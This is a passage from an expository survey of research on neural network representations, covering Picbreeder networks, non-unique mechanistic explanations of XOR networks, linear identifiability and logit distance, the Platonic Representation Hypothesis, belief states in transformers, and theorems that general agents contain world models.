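The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program made the next generation by mutating the networks that produced them and sometimes combining those networks. Over many generations, users arrived at an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in a standard layered form that performed the same computation. They then gave a copy of this architecture random weights and trained it in the usual way, by gradient descent, to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels.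 The trained network's picture looked the same as the original.

The internal images were very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had 12 layers of irregular patterns and became symmetric only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, the image typically changed in a coherent way, such as the mouth opening or one eye closing. Varying single weights in the trained network distorted the skull. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple.

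Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce two faults. A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, through several separate pieces. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing an apple's size, for example, also alters its stem. They expect both faults to harm creativity, further learning and generalisation where data are sparse. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the core of the hypothesis as a gap between observation and intervention, meaning that two representations can match on everything one observes and still respond differently when someone changes them.

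Kumar and colleagues discuss several objections to their own interpretation:

- **Hidden order.** The trained network might be orderly if one looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. A standard method for finding such combinations revealed slightly more structure, but far less than in the evolved network. Varying many weights together in random directions still distorted the trained network's picture.
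- **Unusual neurons.** Picbreeder networks mix wave-like, bell-shaped and other response functions. Training a network with only the standard response function, ReLU, also gave disorganised internal images.
- **Too little data.** A network that had to draw many skulls might discover that they are all symmetric. Kumar and colleagues grant this and leave the experiment to future work.

The most serious objection seems to be that a network that has to reproduce only one picture gains little from representing symmetry as a general rule. Ordinary training can sometimes unify what it first learned piecemeal, as when networks trained on modular addition replaced memorised answers with a single procedure. Picbreeder users also kept the images whose variations they liked, so it is not surprising that changing a weight in one of these evolved networks tends to give results that people find meaningful.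 Finally, the experiments changed weights without training the networks on anything further, so the predicted harm to learning is still an inference.

The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but every time it was asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it gave 10 instead of 9. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that it used different procedures. But it might have used the same procedure and misread the numbers in one of the questions. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They say this could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that it had learned enough separate tricks to cover more cases. By their own argument, only examining the network's internals could show which.

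### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether examining a network's internals gives a single explanation of how it works. They used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A mechanistic explanation of this network has to identify the circuit, which is the set of neurons and connections that perform the computation, and the algorithm that the circuit carries out.

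In the first of two searches for explanations, Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, treating activity above a chosen cut-off as one value and activity below it as the other. An interpretation was valid if the gates always matched the activity. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, making about 45,500 across all 85.

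In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, for example "A or B, but not both A and B", and looked for neurons that held its intermediate results. They tested the chosen neurons with a causal intervention, recording their values on one input and inserting those values while the network ran on another. For every pair of inputs, the network's output had to match what the algorithm would give if the corresponding intermediate result were swapped in the same way. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, and together the two fitted the network in 159 different ways.

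Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one fit in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

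These counts overstate the disagreement, because a circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a new circuit, and many interpretations are nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. They contain only six different ways of choosing the neurons' cut-offs, and otherwise differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of signals that never occur in normal operation.

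But those six differ in meaningful ways. One neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether the inputs are both 0, different or both 1. With a cut-off of 0.777 it tests whether both inputs are 1, whereas with a cut-off of 0.987 it computes XOR itself. The answer therefore first appears at a different place in the network under each reading. The search for interpretations gives no reason to prefer either reading, though a causal intervention might. The second search did use interventions and still left more than one algorithm.

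### Choosing a level of description

One reply to all these cases is that a mechanism only has to be unique at a chosen level of description. Two programs can both use breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, while storing their lists differently. McCracken and colleagues use this example to explain how the clock and pizza mechanisms can share an algorithm. Similarly, one can claim that a network encodes the Othello board without specifying which neurons do so.

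Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that explanations at different levels can coexist, so they compared only explanations of the same behaviour, at the level of logic gates, judged by the same criteria. More than one explanation remained, even when they preferred the simplest circuit. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out.

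A researcher can always describe a network more coarsely until the competing explanations agree. At the coarsest level, they agree that the network computes XOR, but this describes only its function. Moving to a coarser level works as a reply only if the explanations agree at a level that still describes how the network gets its answers. Modular addition seems to have such a level, because the Clock and Pizza algorithms share a scheme. XOR may not, because with only four possible inputs, an algorithm hardly differs from a lookup table.

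Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Several incompatible explanations could then be equally acceptable. Someone who wants to know what the network contains needs more than prediction and control, but may not need a unique explanation. If every explanation that passes the tests includes an encoding of the board, the claim that the network encodes the board is well supported, even if nobody knows which explanation is right.

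## What matching output probabilities imply about representations

Two networks can give the same answers by different algorithms, as the clock and pizza networks do. But classifiers and language models also assign a probability to every possible output. If two models agree exactly on all these probabilities, the vectors in their final layers are provably the same up to a simple transformation. In practice, separately trained models agree only approximately, and then the vectors can be very different.

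### The linear identifiability theorem

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, called the embedding. Each possible output y, such as a class or a token, has its own vector g(y) of M numbers, the unembedding. The model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The result, f(x)·g(y), is the logit of y, and the model converts the logits into probabilities:

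p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that this formula covers BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image models. When one compares two outputs a and b for the same input, the sum cancels:

ln [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

Suppose that M = 1, and that g(a) − g(b) is 2 in one model and 6 in another. If the models give identical probabilities, the embedding of every input in the model with the smaller difference has to be three times its embedding in the other. For larger M, one needs M such equations, from M pairs of outputs whose differences point in independent directions. Solving them gives

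f(x) = A f′(x)

where f′ is the other model's embedding and A is an invertible M × M matrix that is the same for every input. Such a matrix can rotate, stretch or shear the space of embeddings, but it cannot bend it or swap two regions while leaving the rest in place. In the language of statistics, the embeddings are identifiable up to an invertible linear map.

The theorem assumes a diversity condition, that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings both vary in all M directions. A model must therefore have at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has embeddings of 768 numbers and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the required 769. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its embeddings have at most nine numbers.

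An invertible linear map preserves everything a linear probe can read. If a linear probe can read a reviewer's sentiment from one model's embeddings, another can read it equally well from the other model's. The map doesn't preserve the role of single neurons, so a sentiment neuron in one model may correspond to a mixture of hundreds of neurons in the other. The theorem shows that the two models encode the same things in this layer, but not what those things are.

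The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. The function f can be a network of any depth and design, so a clock network and a pizza network could have matching final embeddings and still differ at the step where one multiplies and the other averages. Extending the theorem to earlier layers is an open problem.

Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a direction in each of two models' embedding spaces such that the inputs' positions along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible, then repeats the search in the remaining directions. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two sets of embeddings exactly. The models' last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers tested. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because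 the four models do not give identical probabilities, but the result is in line with it. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 images, separately trained networks had more similar embeddings when they were wider or trained on more data.

### Four labels in a plane

The theorem assumes that two models give identical probabilities, which a test score cannot establish. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations if the closeness between the probabilities is measured by KL divergence.

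An example with four labels in two dimensions shows why. Let the unembeddings of labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 be arrows of length ρ pointing east, north, west and south. Each input's embedding is an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way as the unembedding of its correct label. A second model is identical except that label 2 now points west and label 3 north, and the embeddings of their inputs have moved with them.

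For an input with label 1, the original model's logits are ρ for label 1, 0 for labels 2 and 4, and −ρ for label 3. At ρ = 5 the probabilities are 98.7% for label 1, 0.66% each for labels 2 and 4, and 0.0045% for label 3. The swapped model gives the same figures with labels 2 and 3 exchanged. The two models disagree only about which wrong label is the least likely, and the same is true for inputs with the other three labels. The KL divergence is therefore the same for every input:

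KL = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

This is about 0.033 nats at ρ = 5 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, which the loss uses.) Increasing ρ can bring the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The embeddings do not change with ρ, and no linear map connects the two sets. Linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but inputs with labels 1 and 3 have opposite embeddings in the original model and perpendicular ones in the swapped model. The average canonical correlation is 0.5 for every ρ, because one pair of directions is perfectly correlated and the other is uncorrelated.

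Both models classify every input correctly and have exactly the same loss, about 0.013 at ρ = 5 and 0.00009 at ρ = 10, so no test score can distinguish them. Nielsen and colleagues prove more generally that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. In a numerical version of their construction, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew longer, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

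This happens because KL divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the label. If a model gives "cat" nearly all the probability for a picture, changing how it divides the rest between "chair" and "spaceship" barely affects the divergence. But the angles between the embedding and the unembeddings of those unlikely labels count as much as any others when one looks for a linear map.

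### Trained networks

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this effect in trained networks, not just ones constructed by hand. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. Images of the same class formed clusters, but the order of the clusters changed between training runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

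This is good evidence that models with equal scores can arrange their embeddings differently. It is weaker evidence about models separated by a small KL divergence, because the divergence between these two was not small, at about 1.1 nats. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, far fewer than classifiers normally use, which left little room for ten clusters.

Another experiment gives some reason to expect more similar embeddings in larger networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers between 16 and 256 units wide to classify points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with twenty copies of each network. Among copies with over 90% accuracy, those of wider networks had more similar output probabilities and more similar embeddings. Since the theory allows dissimilar embeddings at any width, the similarity presumably comes from the inductive bias of wide networks.

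### Logit distance

A guarantee for models that only roughly agree requires a distance that also counts disagreements about unlikely outputs. The 2025 paper proposed one based on how the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the embeddings, measured from 0 (a match) to 1, is at most 2Mε. The bound is therefore useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for embeddings of two numbers (M = 2). The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be useful.

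Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. Write u(x) for the list of a model's logits, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance is the average over inputs of the squared differences between the two lists:

d² = E[‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²]

They prove that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mv)

where v is the variance of one model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions available to them. If d² is 1% of Mv, the average correlation is at least 0.99.

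In the plane example, two of the four logits differ by ρ for every input, so d is √2 × ρ. As ρ increases from 5 to 10, d grows from 7.1 to 14.1 while the KL divergence shrinks. The variance v is ρ², so the bound shows only that the correlation is at least 0, which is uninformative, as it should be when the embeddings do not match.

A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if neither model ever gives any output a probability below some τ (which must be less than one third):

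d² ≤ (4(ln τ)² / τ) × KL

However, this bound is too weak to be much use. At ρ = 10, the smallest probability in the plane example is about two in a billion, so the formula allows d² to be as large as 350 million, when it is actually 200. A language model divides its probability among tens of thousands of tokens, so its smallest probabilities must be tiny too.

### Students that lose what the teacher knew

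These results matter for distillation, in which engineers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The standard method minimises the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two methods that match logits, using artificial pictures of birds in 33 classes. Each picture also had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The researchers trained the teacher so that a linear probe could read the attribute from its embeddings.

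| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute | Average canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify the attribute correctly about 3% of the time. The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at naming the class of bird, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the attribute from its embeddings. A researcher who had probed the teacher would have been wrong to assume that an equally accurate student contained the same information.

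The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of KL divergence, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the student trained to minimise it. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each training method worked. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the gap was smaller, with average correlations of about 0.77 for the logit students and 0.52 for the other student. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models. They warn that a teacher's logits for very unlikely outputs may be noise, which a student would learn by matching them.

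### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The theory allows good models to differ, but many researchers find that models become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, go further and propose that networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either come to represent the world that produces them.

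Huh and colleagues compare models with embeddings of different sizes by counting shared neighbours. They take pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others whose embeddings are closest in a vision model, then do the same for its caption in a language model. If three of the ten neighbours are the same in both lists, the score for that item is 0.3. The alignment of two models is the average score across all items.

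"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) reports that language models with a lower loss on ordinary text were better aligned with vision models. The most closely aligned vision models were versions of CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text, but the trend also appeared in models that had seen only pictures. More detailed captions raised the alignment too. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more like each other.

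The highest alignment score between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a thousand items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, a sequence of separate events that every medium records without loss. The learners in this world train by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. Their ideal embeddings satisfy, up to a constant,

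f(a)·f(b) = ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a)P(b))]

If thunder and lightning occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. The picture and the word for each event have the same frequencies as the event itself, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same table of similarities.

Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues themselves observe that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even in the ideal case, where no information is lost, the models share only a record of which things occur together. That record may be enough to place cities or colours roughly where they belong, but it is much less than a world model in the sense of a transition function.

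### How to measure similarity

A claim that two representations are similar depends on which differences the measure ignores:

| Measure | What it compares | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Average canonical correlation | Best-matching directions | Any invertible linear map |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |
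| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation and reflection |
| Representational similarity analysis | Tables of dissimilarities between inputs | Depends on the dissimilarity used |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Lists of closest inputs | Any change that leaves the lists the same |
| Model stitching | Performance of a network joined from parts of two others | Whatever the joining layer can correct |

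*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that common ways of using these measures overstate the convergence of large models. Unrelated embeddings have a CKA above zero when the number of inputs is limited, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions. Larger models usually have wider layers, so they get higher similarity scores even if their representations are no more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model, this is the highest of 768 scores, which will be high partly by chance. Other researchers proposed corrections to CKA in 2024 and 2025, but these did not cover other measures or the search over layers.

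Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects. Many times over, they shuffle the captions at random so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed becomes the new zero. If that cutoff is 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation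 Hypothesis. Some global convergence may remain, since the corrected correlation for CKA is still 0.45. The language models also came from only three families, all older than current ones.

Their result is compatible with the counterexample of Nielsen and colleagues. Suppose the inputs for each label in the plane example form a small cluster around the label's direction, and each cluster is arranged the same way in both models. Swapping two clusters leaves every input's nearest neighbours unchanged, so the models would score close to 1 on mutual nearest neighbours even though no linear map connects them. Agreement on nearest neighbours is therefore weaker than the agreement the identifiability theorem would guarantee.

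Philosophical critics object to inferring from models' convergence that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different media align, but describes the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Models could become more alike because their training data share an accidental regularity, such as the copyright watermark on the horse photographs.

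Most evidence for convergence also concerns single pictures and pieces of text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to study whether models converge in how they represent the effects of actions.

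## What optimal prediction and competent action require a model to encode

Some theorems let us infer what a model must encode from how well it performs, but they assume much more than a low generalisation error. Those about prediction assume a model that predicts a sequence as well as possible, and those about action assume an agent that reliably achieves a large set of goals.

### Causal states

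Suppose a machine prints an endless string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length, as in 0110011110. The machine has two internal states. In state A, it either prints a 0 and stays in A or prints a 1 and moves to state B, with equal probability. In state B, it always prints a 1 and returns to A. Once an observer has seen a 0, the best prediction depends only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1.

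Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, call such groups of histories causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. "Causal" here means only that the same mix of futures follows every history in the group. The example has two causal states, which correspond to A and B.

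Knowing a system's causal state leaves no more uncertainty about its future than knowing its whole past, and no summary of the past can leave less. The causal states and the transitions between them form what *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls a system's "unique optimal predictor of minimal size". *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that size means the amount of information the states store. The machine is in A two thirds of the time, so this amount is about 0.92 bits.

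An optimal predictor has to keep the causal states apart. The argument is simplest for a recurrent network that carries nothing forward from the past except its current activations. Suppose these were identical after two histories from different causal states. At least one future is more probable after the first history than after the second. If the network reads that future symbol by symbol, its activations stay identical in the two cases, and so do its predictions. But the probability of a whole future is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so the correct predictions must differ at some step, and the network gets at least one of them wrong. (For deterministic automata, a related theorem equates exact next-token prediction with recovering the automaton, and the next section applies it to taxi routes.)

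An optimal predictor may also draw distinctions it does not need, for example by storing the whole string. The argument also applies only to predictors that are exactly optimal. Suppose a predictor counts correctly up to 19 consecutive 1s, then loses track and gives 1 a probability of two thirds until the next 0. It loses track at only about one position in 1,000, so its average loss is 0.4623 per symbol, compared with a minimum of 0.4621. Only a very large test would distinguish it from a predictor that had learned the rule.

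### Belief states in transformers

Often an observer cannot tell which state a process is in. Someone who starts reading the machine's output in the middle knows only that it spends two thirds of its time in A, so the initial probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the first symbol is a 1, the two states become equally likely. A second 1 restores the original probabilities, and this alternation continues until a 0 shows that the machine is in A. Researchers call such a set of probabilities over hidden states a belief state. The rule for updating it is

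η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the list of current probabilities, x is the symbol just read, and T(x) is a table with the probability of printing x while moving from each state to each other state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether trained transformers encode belief states. They used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states lie in a triangle and form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. After training a small transformer to predict the next token, they fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief state for each input. The mapped activations closely reproduced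 the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the best map placed every input at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

In Mess3, however, distances between belief states largely match distances between next-token probabilities, which the final layer has to encode anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows the position in the cycle gives the first and second bits the same 50:50 odds, but the probabilities of the bits that follow are different. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's encodings matched distances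 between belief states well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore encoded information that is not needed to predict the next token but is needed to predict later ones. The researchers found this encoding in the combined activations of all layers, but not in any single layer.

These results go beyond what the theory guarantees. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for recurrent networks does not carry over directly to transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens at every step. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly, although a linear map cannot recover the belief states from it. Optimal prediction therefore does not require the linear arrangement that training happened to produce. The arrangement also does not show the steps of the computation. *Constrained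 belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that only the final activations of transformers trained on Mess3 match the belief states. Partway through the network, the activations form a different fractal, which attention builds by adding weighted vectors.

All of these processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect belief states for natural language to need more dimensions than a transformer has, so a transformer could encode them only in compressed form. They did not test whether their transformers used the belief states to make predictions.

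A perfect predictor of text would have to encode everything in the earlier text that bears on the later text. That could be an enormous amount, but it would not identify what produced the text, because infinitely many hidden machines can generate the same process and predictive success cannot distinguish between them. Even a perfect predictor would therefore not fully support Sutskever's claim about understanding the reality behind a text.

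### Grid walkers

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares two kinds of network on a task simple enough for exact calculation. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and makes 20 moves, each one step left, right, up or down, to finish at a given endpoint. Each training example is chosen at random from the walks that meet this condition. The network reads the first few moves and predicts the next one.

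If the endpoint is the centre and the first four moves all go right, the walker has 16 moves left to get back. Its next move is left with a probability of 39%, right with 14%, and up or down with 23% each. The future depends only on the walker's position and the number of moves made, so these make up the world state. The probabilities for the next move alone often depend on less than the full world state. In one variant, obstacles block the squares on both sides of three different positions, so the walker can only go up or down from each, with equal probability. One of these positions is the endpoint, so their longer-term futures differ.

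The transformers reached the lowest possible loss. Immediately after the first attention step, three quantities accounted for 86–99% of the variation in their activations: the average horizontal displacement per move, the average vertical displacement per move, and the logarithm of the number of moves. Attention computed the two displacements by averaging over the moves so far, representing opposite directions with opposite vectors. Later steps converted the three quantities into probabilities for the next move. The transformers distinguished between the three positions between obstacles, although the next move does not depend on which one the walker is in.

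The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. Linear probes could read the world state from their activations too. But the three quantities accounted for only part of the variation in the activations, because the networks mixed the world state with other information and had no separate stage for it.

The loss in this experiment covers every possible opening sequence, weighted by its exact probability. Two networks that reach the minimum must therefore compute almost the same function, so the experiment compares only their mechanisms. Optimal prediction required both kinds of network to track the walker's position, but how they arranged this information depended on their architecture. The paper describes this as a case of Breiman's Rashomon effect. However, the grid is a very easy world because the moves fully determine the position. The researchers also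 did not test the networks under any distribution shift.

### Regulators and causal models

In "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (1970), Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby defined a good regulator as one that minimises the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. They proved that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system, and they interpreted this fixed assignment of responses to states as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the proof establishes much less than the title suggests. Taken literally, the title would imply that any thermostat that works well models the room.

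The assignment can be trivial, because a regulator that always does the same thing also satisfies the theorem. For example, a valve that stays shut makes the flow perfectly predictable by keeping it at zero, yet the valve's position does not depend on the pressure behind it. Low entropy is also an odd standard for good regulation, since a heater that reliably keeps a bedroom at 50°C meets it.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the stronger result that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model contains more than the probabilities of what follows each action. Suppose an agent has recorded how often fires and ringing alarms occur together after each of its actions. The same frequencies could arise whether fires set off alarms or alarms started fires. The agent can plan without knowing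 which is true as long as the building stays the same. But if someone disconnects the alarm, only an agent that knows the direction of the effect can work out that there may now be a fire without the alarm ringing.

### The general agents theorem

The 2025 theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The transition function P gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities stay fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. A world model here is an approximation of P.

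A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal of depth n is a series of n simple goals to achieve in order. A goal can also consist of several alternative series, and the agent succeeds by completing any of them. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a robot must either repair a faulty machine in a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

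The proof describes how an outsider can work out P from the agent's choices. Suppose a push opens a certain sticky door with a probability of 0.3. The outsider, who wants to find this number, tells the robot to achieve either of two goals:

- turn left now, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right now, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times

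The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier goal, and its first turn shows which goal it chose. For k = 2, the first goal has a 38% chance of success and the second 62%, so a perfect robot turns right. For k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it turns left. The outsider raises k from 0 until the robot switches from right to left, then divides that k by the number of pushes to get 3/10. A robot with δ = 0.2 would have to switch at the same point, because turning left at k = 2 would succeed only 62% as often as turning right.

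Each push takes two simple goals (push the door, then get the required result), and the first turn takes one, so ten pushes have a depth of 21. For a perfect or imperfect agent, the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the maximum error is 0.22 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fail badly on most goals, but if the same δ holds up to n = 101, the maximum error is still only 0.22. Long goals are therefore very informative even about poor agents. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 101, the maximum error is 0.014, which is larger than P, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned that the event ever happens.

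A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limit on P beyond the fact that it lies between 0 and 1. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good whatever the value of P. The agent's choices can show that one action is at least as likely as another to bring about a state, but not how likely either is.

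### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With 10,000 steps, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for goals of depth 200. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because these agents knew too little for longer goals to reveal much more.

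Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the maximum error. This suggests that a low average failure rate can be enough in practice.

But the agents in this experiment were built to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. The extraction method used only the agents' choices. An agent with 10,000 steps tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in the agents' own models. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model that an agent already has, but no evidence that agents built without one acquire it.

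### Chance and partial observation

The theorem assumes that the agent sees every state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two goals achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, at 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0 and a depth of 101.

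Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals suffice. Many different sequences of successes and failures meet the goal "at most k openings in ten pushes". The outsider can instead offer the agent a choice between opening the door on the next push and failing to open it several times in a row. If P = 0.3, a perfect agent chooses three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), but chooses one success over four failures in a row (24%). These two choices place P between 0.28 and 0.32.

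The result for partial observation holds even if all states look the same and the agent never knows where it is. The goals still refer to the true states, and there is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make the required number of attempts. Only its first move, which commits it to one of the two goals, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could achieve a goal without realising it. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because an agent in this world could then be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. It might also fail if slowness were penalised.

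This case makes it easier to see why the original proof works. An agent given one of its either-or goals must in effect judge which of two events is more likely, so it is not very surprising that reliably good choices reveal the probabilities. Few everyday tasks have this form. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also suffice, but leave identifying them to future work.

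### Whether the agent uses the model

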